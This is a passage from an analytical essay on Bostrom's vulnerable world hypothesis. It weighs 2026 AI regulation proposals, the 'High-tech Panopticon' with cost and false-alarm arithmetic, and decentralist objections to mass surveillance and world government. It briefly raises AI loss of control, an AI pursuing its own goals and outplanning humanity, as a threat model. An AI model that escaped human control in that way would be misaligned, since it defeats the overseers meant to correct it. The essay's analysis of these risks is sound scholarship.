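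Bostrom's definition allows a general test to cover a dangerous technology without also covering the science behind it. Quantum mechanics helped make nuclear weapons possible, but it did not make devastation extremely likely, because a bomb also requires scarce fissile material. A government can therefore restrict the steps closest to the weapon and leave the underlying science alone. Bostrom thinks people should not work on laser isotope separation, which could make it possible to enrich uranium with less energy and in smaller plants, but he doesn't propose giving up physics.

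This answer works only if there is a difficult step to restrict, and the "easy nukes" scenario has no such step. Nielsen once believed that societies should pursue science aggressively and restrict only clearly harmful applications. Because of the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nielsen now doubts that this principle should apply forever, but has not settled on a replacement.

The answer also works better for the misuse of AI than for loss of control. A developer can block help with dangerous virology and leave most other uses alone, even if the boundary is hard to draw. But if the danger is a machine that can outplan humanity, it comes from the same general ability that makes AI useful. Getting from nuclear physics to a bomb takes a narrow application such as enrichment, whereas this ability could cause harm without one. Someone who applied the same rule to every field might therefore restrict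 particular experiments in biology, but in AI restrict the most capable systems as a whole.

### What a regulator could do with it

A law against technologies that would devastate civilization by default would be almost impossible to apply, because companies would not know whether it covered them and a court would have no good way to decide. By contrast, two AI proposals published on 30 November 2026 specify which organisations or systems they would cover and what should happen to them.

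*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for American legislation on companies that build the most advanced AI. The companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei also wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

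The other proposal, from the British Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), calls on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to turn this principle into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes in *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

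Many of these measures would make equal sense in a law about virology. Such a law could require laboratories to assess risks, report incidents and admit inspectors, and could let the government stop a dangerous experiment. Only the principle of human control and the speed limit are specific to AI. Unlike a virus, an AI model can help to build a better successor, and a slower pace would give people more time to test each model. Both measures are aimed at loss of control, the danger that fits Bostrom's types least well.

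Amodei treats misuse and loss of control as separate problems, while Nielsen treats them as forms of the same problem. Amodei writes that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it does internally, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. This division is more useful to a regulator than the idea of concentrated destructive power because it identifies things an inspector could check.

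Amodei also rejects the view that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Bostrom's position is closer to Amodei's than his urn metaphor might suggest, because under Bostrom's hypothesis, whether a technology leads to devastation depends on how the world governs it. The urn can give the impression of fixed odds because each ball has its colour before anyone draws it.

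Bostrom and Amodei differ more in how much they expect from good decisions by individual developers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as writing of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Bostrom worries that when many people can make the choice, one bad decision may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Amodei partly allows for this by asking for legislation instead of relying on companies to regulate themselves, but an American law would not bind a developer in another country.

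Specific proposals can also fail. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. American AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, although Stanton thought this could change once the Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January. The Manchester Compact was still only a plan.

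The general test can guide the choice of specific laws but cannot replace them. Bostrom recommends starting with the fields where black balls seem most likely. Comparing fields also exposes gaps in laws. A law on AI developers, for instance, would do nothing about a biologist who, without using AI, discovered and published an easy way to make a pandemic virus. Nielsen hopes to find a way to align markets and liberal institutions with differential technological development, which would make both programmable biology and AI safe, but has no worked-out design for it.

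### Where the inconsistency goes

A techno-optimist who adopts the general test can't cite extreme, irreversible and uncontrollable harm as a reason for caution about AI and ignore the same properties in other technologies. They must examine engineered pathogens, for example, on the same terms. AI may still end up with the strictest rules, because it could pursue its own goals, its danger comes from general ability, and it might leave no survivors. But these would be findings about AI that people could dispute with evidence, and they could turn out to apply to another technology too.

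People can still apply a general rule inconsistently. The estimates are so uncertain that someone who likes biotechnology and distrusts AI could choose low probabilities for biotechnology and high ones for AI, which would be harder to notice than an open exception. Honest people also disagree widely. Nielsen describes a long email exchange with a respected acquaintance who thought the vulnerable world hypothesis extremely unlikely, while Nielsen thought it was probably true. Neither could prove their view, and Nielsen attributes the disagreement to their different expertise and experience. It would help if people stated their odds for every field using the same threshold and time period, so that others could at least see where they had treated one field more leniently.

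Inconsistency can also return when people choose remedies. Buterin can defend considering an emergency brake for AI but not for biology if he has good reason to think defences will keep up with engineered viruses but not with a superintelligent machine. If defences against viruses would also arrive too late, his reasoning supports a brake on some biological research too.

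## How the argument arrives at mass surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers four responses to a possible black ball: restricting technology, changing what people want, creating extremely effective policing, and establishing effective global governance. Each would remove one of the conditions in his hypothesis. He argues that the first two can't do enough, which leaves policing and global governance.

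This argument by elimination leaves out one option, because a good enough defence would also remove a vulnerability without anyone leaving the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom accepts this, but he thinks that for some technologies a defence may take much longer to develop than the weapon, or may never be good enough. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how common such technologies are.

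### Giving up technology, or changing what people want

Bostrom counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so stopping technological development would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and thinks that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He favours giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research, but this protects people only from dangers they can foresee.

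The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, which is critical of Bostrom, objects that it isn't clear we must assume technological development will continue. This is logically fair, since the hypothesis is conditional on continued development. But stopping development would mean stopping it in every country, which would itself require very strong global governance.

Changing people's motives would help more with some types of vulnerability than others. Bostrom expects it to do little about Type-1, where destruction is too easy, for the reasons given earlier about halving the apocalyptic residual. It could help much more with Type-2a, where the danger comes from a few powerful actors. "Safe first strike" would be far less alarming if the two nuclear powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Making a few governments more peaceful is difficult, but easier than changing the minds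 of almost everyone in the residual.

For Type-2b, where many small harms add up, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction X of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that half of humanity would give in at a small value of X, perhaps less than 1 per cent, or $300 for somebody who earns $30,000. His evidence is how little most people give to charity, although he adds that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. If a dramatic rise in altruism doubled that threshold from 1 to 2 per cent of income, it would save civilization only if the private gain fell between those two figures.

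### Secrecy, deterrence and caution

Bostrom also considers narrower measures, such as governments keeping a dangerous discovery secret. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all information about nuclear weapon design is classified as soon as anybody produces it, unless the government releases it. But American agencies failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s, and a public argument over whether to publish certain avian flu research may have drawn more attention to the results. Bostrom concedes that this record is biased, because successful suppression might leave no public trace. Even perfect secrecy, however, can't stop somebody else from making the same discovery.

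Restricting materials works for uranium but not for glass and batteries. Deterrence works on people who fear punishment. The apocalyptic residual is by definition made up of people who don't, so some of them would attack even if they were certain to be caught.

Greater caution helps most with Type-0, where the harm would be accidental. A careful developer might find the hidden risk in time, but this achieves little if less careful developers then go ahead. One cautious government can't do much about an arms race, nor can one cautious citizen about terrorism or emissions. Risk assessment reduces danger only if somebody acts on it, and it can increase the danger by showing people what is possible.

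### Which remedy fits which vulnerability

Preventive policing and global governance deal with different problems. If anyone can build a city-destroying bomb, the police must stop every bomber before the explosion, because punishment afterwards doesn't restore the city. In the "worse global warming" scenario, dangerous emissions take years to accumulate, so the authorities can penalize polluters after the fact, and a few who escape do little harm. The outcome depends on whether enough states adopt the rules.

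Policing at home does little to prevent a nuclear first strike, since the attacker is a government. Bostrom thinks it could even make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. But better surveillance might make it easier to check whether a country was obeying an arms treaty.

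A world institution strong enough to overrule states could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons, then send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. Alternatively, it could keep its own arsenal in case a state broke the agreement.

Some vulnerabilities require both mass surveillance and global governance. Suppose a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions of people. If one country refused to monitor its citizens closely enough, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, an attacker could work there and endanger everybody else. Bostrom compares such a country, even one whose government is admirable in other respects, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other states would want a way to compel it to monitor its citizens.

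| Type of vulnerability | Preventive policing | Strong global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: destruction is too easy | Essential | Needed if any state refuses to police its territory |
| Type-2a: powerful actors have incentives to destroy | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b: many small harms add up | Seldom needed if the harm is slow and visible | Needed to make every state take part |
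| Type-0: unforeseen accident | Little help | Helps only if the institution is more cautious or better informed than developers |

Bostrom claims that the two remedies together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities, and the last row of the table helps explain why he doesn't say all. In a true Type-0 case, even perfectly coordinated people would have gone ahead, so coordination alone can't save them. He also notes that leaders with great powers of surveillance might become either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

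The capacities Bostrom has in mind are narrower than the phrase "world government" suggests. The police would need extreme reliability only in suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. The global institution would have to prevent great-power wars, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst environmental disasters, but it could leave trade or human rights alone. It would not have to be democratic, and a single superpower would be enough if it was dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Bostrom presents this as a consequence of his definitions, which require little of a government apart from preventing catastrophe.

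### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify what the wearer is doing.

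If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the recording to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police might arrest the few people who ignore repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

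The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, the software shows an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and sends it to the authorities only if at least ten think it deserves investigation. Encryption wouldn't protect a plotter's messages, because the cameras could record whatever the plotter typed or read.

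#### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When he published this in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so monitoring everyone would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). The claim held only for GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure, the cost was 0.8 per cent of world GDP (about $135 trillion).

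Market exchange rates are probably the better basis for cameras and computers, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while purchasing power parity suits the wages of local officers. By 2026 the claim held by either measure. Monitoring 8.3 billion people at $140 each would cost about $1.16 trillion. World GDP had passed $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so the cost would be a little under 1 per cent of it. At purchasing power parity, world GDP was well over $200 trillion, so the share would be roughly half of 1 per cent.

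The share of income needed would vary widely between countries. In a country where GDP per person is $1,000, the system would cost 14 per cent of national income. Since a gap in one country's surveillance could endanger all the others, rich countries would probably have to pay for the system in poor ones.

The $140 is also a condition, not an estimate of the actual price. It comes to 38 cents per person per day, so the system could stay within that cost only if the AI rarely referred cases to people. If each wearer set off one five-minute review a year, the world would need about 370,000 full-time officers. One review a day would require about 135 million.

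Bostrom thinks the Panopticon could plausibly save money overall at that price if it worked as advertised, because it would nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on courts and prisons.

#### What AI could do by 2026

AI was the most speculative part of the Panopticon in 2019, but it is now much closer to existing. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report on tools that let intelligence officers search huge amounts of video by describing what they want to find. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. A European official whose country uses the new technology in its cities told the newspaper, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". For example, an officer can search for two men handing over a bag, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a car that keeps driving past the same place.

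Software can also analyze what people say and write. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that governments had been able to collect phone calls and social media posts for a couple of decades, but needed a human analyst to read each person's messages. He said AI could assess everybody's political opinions at once and, combined with facial recognition and credit card records, could give a state a good idea of what each person was doing, thinking and planning. In 2024 he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that current or very near-term technology could probably analyze speech and writing fairly accurately.

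These abilities fall short of the Panopticon in two ways. First, street cameras don't show what happens in a kitchen or private laboratory, where somebody would prepare a Type-1 attack. Second, an officer who searches for a bag changing hands already has a suspicion to follow up, whereas the Panopticon would have to detect preparations for mass destruction, possibly by a new method, among the harmless activities of billions of people. The official's enthusiasm isn't evidence of how often such software would be wrong.

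### False alarms and missed plotters

The earlier figure was 8,000 would-be attackers among 8 billion people. If all 8,000 were plotting mass destruction, a system that identified every one of them and wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of everybody else would still flag about 800,000 innocent people. Anyone it flagged would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being guilty.

Bostrom expects that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. A milder version would keep such people away from the necessary equipment, or require only them to wear freedom tags.

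The ratio gets worse if plotters are rarer. With 80 of them in the world, the same error rate would produce 10,000 innocent suspects for each one. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system assesses each person. If it assessed everybody once a day and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of innocent people each time, it would raise 800,000 false alarms a day, or about 292 million a year. To keep the total at 800,000 a year, it could make only one mistake in every 3.65 million daily assessments.

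In the Panopticon, a false alarm need not lead to prison, since an officer might only ask the wearer what they are doing. Careful review could therefore prevent most of the harm to innocent people, but reviewers make mistakes. If they correctly cleared 99 per cent of the 800,000 innocent suspects and wrongly cleared 1 per cent of the plotters, 8,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion and 80 plotters would go free.

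Eighty missed plotters might be tolerable, though still an appalling disaster, if each could destroy one city. If one success could devastate civilization, even one would be too many. The table gives the chance of stopping all 8,000 plotters, assuming that each has the same independent chance of getting through and that everyone who gets through succeeds.

| Share of plotters intercepted | Expected number who get through | Chance that nobody gets through |
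|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99.2% |

For a 99 per cent chance of survival against one group of 8,000 plotters, the system's chance of missing any given plotter could be no more than about one in 800,000. If new plotters kept replacing the ones in prison, the system would have to do equally well against each new group.

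Police can stop an attack more easily when it takes many people or a long time. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of five works for a year. If the police had a 90 per cent chance of detecting each member independently, they would miss all five only once in 100,000 times. If they had a 2 per cent chance each day of noticing a year-long project, they would miss about one project in 1,600. The same daily chance would be almost useless against a weapon that somebody could make in an afternoon. These figures overstate how well the police would do, because real chances are not independent, and a team that evades surveillance one day can probably evade it the next.

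Bostrom recognizes that success would depend on details such as how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can distinguish them from activities that nobody wants to ban. He considers it plausible that a state using existing technology to the fullest could stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range. The arithmetic makes that believable for slow attacks and for attacks that each destroy one city, but even the Panopticon might fail to stop someone with a quick, easy method of killing everyone.

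### Why build the system in advance

Bostrom argues that it could be too late to start building the Panopticon once a black ball has appeared. A leading laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The world could then have only days or hours to respond, but building the Panopticon would take many years, even after the public had agreed to it.

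International agreements are slow as well. States have to accept that a problem exists, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and one country may change its mind while another is still deciding. Everyone understood the danger of nuclear war during the Cold War, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have saved much of the more than $10 trillion that the world spent on them, yet states disarmed only partly. In some cases, the world might even have to act before the danger was obvious to all. This could happen if people denied the danger, or if governments couldn't explain it without teaching others how to exploit it.

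Bostrom therefore suggests that states could build the means of surveillance and interception in advance without using them at anything near full capacity. A society with such a system on standby would already have partly left the semi-anarchic default condition.

A standby system can stop only attacks that take longer to prepare than the system takes to switch on, a weakness he doesn't discuss. A plotter who acted within hours of the blogger's post might still succeed. The system's reliability would also be hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one plotter in 100,000, testers would have to stage about 300,000 realistic plots and see it catch every one. They couldn't measure its false alarms properly without watching a very large number of ordinary people, which standby is supposed to avoid.

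#### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom acknowledges a more serious danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A government that builds the system for emergencies leaves a complete apparatus of control to whoever governs next. He quotes a 2013 warning from the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez supposes that the authorities obey the law for many years. The cameras would still be hard to remove, and they would be too powerful if malicious, panicking or overconfident people ever controlled them.

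Technical safeguards might reduce this risk, for instance by requiring several independent parties to approve each use. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to such a design, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

Bostrom adds that a well-intentioned surveillance system might even lower the overall risk of totalitarianism. A society that built one carefully in calm times might avoid the cruder system that frightened people would build after an attack. This is possible, but it assumes that well-intentioned people would still control the careful system after such an attack.

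A dispute in 2026 gave some idea of how a government and its suppliers might fight over control of surveillance. Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, reports that Anthropic and the American defence department disagreed over how far the department could use the company's AI to watch people in the United States and compile information about them. Anthropic lost its government contract and entered a legal battle over its designation as a threat to national security. A company might therefore limit surveillance by refusing to assist with it, but refusing is expensive, and the government can look for another supplier.

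OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post written from inside the company, concedes that abuse of AI is harder to detect in classified work and notes that the public might never have learned of the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden. The supervisors of Bostrom's freedom officers would face the same problem. If the methods for recognizing a plot had to stay secret so that plotters couldn't evade them, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the officers were looking for bombs or for political opponents.

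### What Bostrom actually concludes

Many readers have taken the paper to recommend mass surveillance. When Bostrom presented the idea at the TED conference in April 2019, Business Insider (2019) reported him as arguing that mass surveillance could be one of the only ways to save humanity. Futurism compared existing surveillance systems with the more exhaustive kind "Bostrom is proposing". The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, but in the article Bostrom said that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

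Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something but may be outweighed by other reasons. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether the world should adopt these measures, all things considered. Even a critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, notes that he argues "pro-tanto" and not "all things considered".

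The misreading is understandable, because Bostrom describes the freedom tag in memorable detail and gives much less space to the dangers of surveillance than to the case for it. He also advises anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas "may be the only way" to gain general protection. But he warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, that people who felt constantly watched might become timid and conventional, and that a bad ideology that captured a world government might never lose power.

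A pro tanto reason to build the Panopticon may not be enough to justify building it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that civilization will be devastated this century without the Panopticon, and that the Panopticon would prevent 80 per cent of such cases, reducing the risk by 8 percentage points. If permanent totalitarianism were as bad as devastation, building the system would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of totalitarianism by less than 8 points. If totalitarianism were five times as bad, because humanity could recover from devastation but not from a regime that nobody could overthrow, the limit would be 1.6 points. Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to say whether the Panopticon would stay below the limit.

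Bostrom's later remarks give a reason to take the larger penalty seriously. He told UnHerd that a global surveillance dystopia could count as an existential catastrophe if it was bad enough and nobody could ever overthrow it. That would be worse than the minimum harm he counts as devastation, from which civilization might recover.

In an undated interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, Bostrom judged that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from making civilization vulnerable to destruction. That leaves some time to prepare, but perhaps not the many years he thinks the Panopticon would take. He also named the use of AI to run totalitarian regimes as one of the risks people will have to manage.

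In an interview on Clearer Thinking, Bostrom said he chose the name "freedom tag" to emphasize how Orwellian the device was, but some people still accused him of advocating it. He expected surveillance to increase whether or not that was good, and thought it might produce a dystopia or something closer to a village where everyone knows who cheats their neighbours. His instinct was to side with "the punks" against the state bureaucracy, but on reflection he was agnostic about what would make the future go best. Asked how likely a black ball was, he gave no probability. The most likely candidates he named were AI tools for designing biological weapons and socially disruptive uses of AI, including surveillance.

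## Why advocates of decentralization reject mass surveillance and world government

Someone can accept the vulnerable world hypothesis as a claim about what technology will do and still reject mass surveillance and world government as remedies, because those are choices about who should hold power. Buterin, Ćirković and the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, a defender of rapid technological progress, all take dangerous inventions seriously, but they expect concentrated power to bring dangers of its own. Bostrom lists these dangers without weighing them.

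### The centre as a source of risk

Buterin cites the freedom tag as an extreme example of seeking safety through central control. In his 2025 essay on d/acc, he objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and his main evidence is Covid. He writes that the pandemic may have come from gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more infectious or harmful to study it) funded by several major governments. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Governments also imposed social distancing and vaccine mandates, and he thinks the political backlash may last for decades.

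Some scientists and intelligence agencies suspect that Covid came from a laboratory accident, while many virologists think people caught it from infected animals. If the virologists are right, Buterin loses his most dramatic example, but his other two don't depend on where the virus came from. When most of the world defers to one health body, a single mistake can misdirect everybody, and a government that protects people by force may lose the cooperation it needs in the next emergency.

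Buterin has a similar worry about AI. He thinks that if superintelligence causes a catastrophe, the most likely culprits are militaries, which have shown over half a century of biological research that they are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. A government that passes a safety law will, by default, exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. A state could therefore monitor all its citizens without monitoring its most dangerous laboratory.

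Nearly all of Buterin's examples involve national governments, or a UN agency that cannot overrule them. This lack of a higher authority is part of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, and he proposes global governance partly to end it. If several governments funded reckless research because nobody could stop them, a body with the power to inspect their laboratories might have stopped them. Buterin's evidence therefore counts more heavily against giving states new powers over their citizens than against creating new powers over states. Bostrom concedes in a note that national policing and global governance might work against each other, since better global coordination could make extremely effective policing less likely, or vice versa.

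A world government might exempt its own laboratories, just as national governments exempt their armies, and no outside government could object. Still, Buterin doesn't reject every global institution, since he would let international bodies restrict AI hardware in an emergency.

### Power that nobody can take back

People eventually corrected the mistake about how Covid spreads, but a world government might make its mistakes permanent. Bostrom shares this worry, because the rulers of such a government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He adds that people might see a government so remote as less legitimate, and that its bureaucracy might stagnate or drift from the public interest.

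One of Bostrom's defenders replied to Tabarrok that extreme surveillance need not last forever. If the danger is greatest during a limited period, the world could watch certain activities very closely until defences improved, and then stop. Tabarrok answered that this works only if people have a reliable way to end those powers, and that Bostrom doesn't supply one. The people who decide when the danger has passed would probably lose their jobs once it had, which would give them a reason to prolong the surveillance.

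Bostrom's better reply is that a careful system built early might pre-empt a cruder one built in panic. Whether this favours building early depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a carefully designed system has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny in peaceful times and a 20 per cent chance if a terrible attack occurs, while a system built in panic after the attack has a 50 per cent chance. If p is the probability of the attack, the risk of tyranny is:

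- 0.10(1 − p) + 0.20p if the careful system already exists
- 0.50p if nobody builds anything until the attack

The two risks of tyranny are equal when p, the probability of the attack, is 0.25. If the attack is less likely than that, building early increases the risk of tyranny. The numbers are invented, and preventing the attack would also count in the system's favour, but Bostrom's reply clearly works only if a crisis is fairly likely.

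The case for mass surveillance also depends on the system's safeguards continuing to work. In another note, Bostrom mentions that somebody might subvert the project while carrying it out, or that flaws might appear only after it had run normally for a while. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other countries to build their own without its democratic safeguards. A democracy that made total surveillance cheap and reliable would spare dictatorships the research needed to do the same.

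Bostrom calls his proposed safeguards "structured transparency". They would divide control among several parties and show each official only the information he or she needs. Buterin has proposed similar tools for the opposite purpose. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, his 2025 essay in defence of privacy recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove facts such as their age or citizenship without revealing who they are. He also wants people to be able to verify what cameras and brain implants do with their data, and to process more of it on their own devices.

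Both men thus hope that cryptography can let others use information about a person without gaining power over that person. In Buterin's version, the information mostly stays with the person. Bostrom's Panopticon has to collect everything first, and its safeguards control who may look at it. If enough of the keyholders colluded, or a new government replaced them all, whoever held the keys could view everything already recorded.

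### What a world government would want

Buterin's main reason for expecting a superintelligent AI to be hostile is instrumental convergence, and Tabarrok applies the same argument to governments. A government that had to prevent catastrophes for centuries would have to stay in office for centuries, so it would have a motive to crush dissent and find scapegoats even if its leaders wanted to protect humanity. Tabarrok guesses that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resent the controls in Bostrom's scenario. If the government killed them all, it would reach Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

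That is a big leap, since few governments kill everyone who resents them. One reader objected that rulers with sufficiently powerful AI would not need to execute people who couldn't threaten them. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom's Panopticon uses AI only to interpret recordings, so its rulers could not ignore resistance. Bostrom's test already covers this danger, because he counts rulers who devastate humanity by killing their own populations as a special case of Type-2a. Anyone who uses the test to argue for a world government must therefore also apply it to that government.

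Tabarrok also expects a world government to hold back harmless inventions, because a static society is easier to control than a growing one. In feudal Europe, landholding families kept power for centuries, until merchants and industrialists became rich enough to demand political influence. Rulers who remembered this might suppress anything that could make new people powerful. Bostrom would have to count that as a very serious harm, since he regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

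#### Who builds the weapons

States have built the most destructive weapons so far. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but Bostrom recounts that they kept working after Germany's defeat. Most of them favoured international control of nuclear energy, but by then they had little influence over the decision. States can also lose control of what they build. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, its leaders at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

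Tabarrok thinks a world government would carry on in the same way. It would need superior weapons to subdue the existing states, and Bostrom himself suggests that it might keep a nuclear arsenal in case one of them rebelled. It would have little use for inventions that only improved ordinary people's lives, but new means of destruction would strengthen its hold on power. It would therefore look for black balls and prevent anyone else from looking for technologies that could counter them.

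This underrates how much rivalry contributed to the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union built their arsenals mainly out of fear of each other, and a world government would have no foreign rivals to fear. Tabarrok answers that some of the deadliest wars were fought within states, and he counts the Thirty Years War and the American Civil War among them. Rebels could frighten a world government, but they would rarely have a superpower's laboratories and factories, so the pressure to invent deadlier weapons would probably be weaker than in the Cold War.

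#### Able but unwilling

Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make "safe first strike" trivial to solve, because the governing institution could forbid every state to use the weapon. Tabarrok replies that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Most governments could tax carbon emissions nationally, yet few do. Many instead subsidize fossil fuels and farming that depletes groundwater, because the beneficiaries are organized and everyone else hardly notices the cost.

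A larger state could make this worse. A country of 80 million people has to take $100 from each person to give an industry $8 billion a year, and some will complain. A world government could raise the same sum by taking a dollar from each person on Earth. Tabarrok adds that one vote among billions would almost never matter, so voters would have even less reason to find out what the government was doing.

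A defender of Bostrom pointed out that a solution can be trivial even if nobody adopts it, and that "effective" may already imply a government that tries to do the right thing. On that reading, Bostrom's claim is true more or less by definition, but it leaves open whether people could ever create such a government, and no existing state is a very encouraging model.

### Many governments or one

Tabarrok calls a world government a single point of failure for civilization, and Bostrom uses the same phrase. How much this matters depends on the type of failure.

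Suppose the world has ten independent governments, each with a 10 per cent chance this century of becoming a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. The chance that all ten do so is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so some people would almost certainly remain free. A single world government with the same risk would have a 10 per cent chance of leaving everyone under tyranny.

Suppose instead that each of the ten governments has a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop somebody from releasing a pathogen that kills billions of people. One failure is enough, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If a world government could keep its own chance of failure to 10 per cent, the world would be much safer under it.

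Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and the advocates of decentralization depends on which of these cases they have in mind. Neither calculation is realistic, because governments copy one another's methods of repression and sometimes conquer their neighbours. The second calculation also makes assumptions that favour world government. If the new government merely took charge of the ten old police forces without changing them, the risk would stay at 65 per cent. Centralization reduces the risk from the pathogen only if it improves the weakest forces.

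Having many governments also helps people discover mistakes. If one country wrongly bans research that would have led to a vaccine, scientists elsewhere can continue it. Tabarrok fears that a world regulator's errors would last a long time because no other organization would be free to work around them. Bostrom agrees that competition and diversity among states can be beneficial. He could reply that an institution confined to great-power war and weapons of mass destruction would leave countries free to experiment with nearly everything else. Vaccine research is a hard case for that reply because it may also help someone make a pathogen, and the institution would have to decide whether it counted as weapons research.

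Tabarrok accepts that international agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and thinks moderate global policing might reduce some of the most obvious risks. But he warns that such rules restrain legitimate users rather than dangerous ones. If the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi, which would use it for power stations, would probably obey, while North Korea might not. This is a fair criticism of weak global governance, but Bostrom could cite it as a reason for stronger governance.

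### Repression and the apocalyptic residual

Ćirković worries that surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, then recruit her for a secret military radio station. By the time a message from another planet warns humanity to stay silent, she despises her own species, so she answers it and invites the aliens to invade.

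Ćirković argues that totalitarianism can add to the apocalyptic residual because some people embrace the regime's contempt for human life, while others, like Ye, become so disillusioned that they lose all sympathy for humanity. He therefore fears a vicious circle in which governments gradually strengthen surveillance and global policing, the growing repression radicalizes more people, and the world becomes more vulnerable to both Type-1 and Type-2a threats. The new danger would presumably then seem to justify still more surveillance.

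A novel can make this mechanism believable, but can't show how common it is. Ye's main collaborator in the same book is a counterexample, an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity. Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known real case, developed in democratic Japan. Ćirković uses "totalitarianism" to cover ideologies as well as regimes, so he could perhaps count Aum as a totalitarian movement. But Aum would then mainly be evidence about the effects of an extreme creed rather than those of being watched.

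Even if surveillance does create more plotters, the increase has to be large to outweigh effective policing. If surveillance multiplies the number of plotters by g and intercepts a share s of them, the number who get through changes by a factor of g(1 − s).

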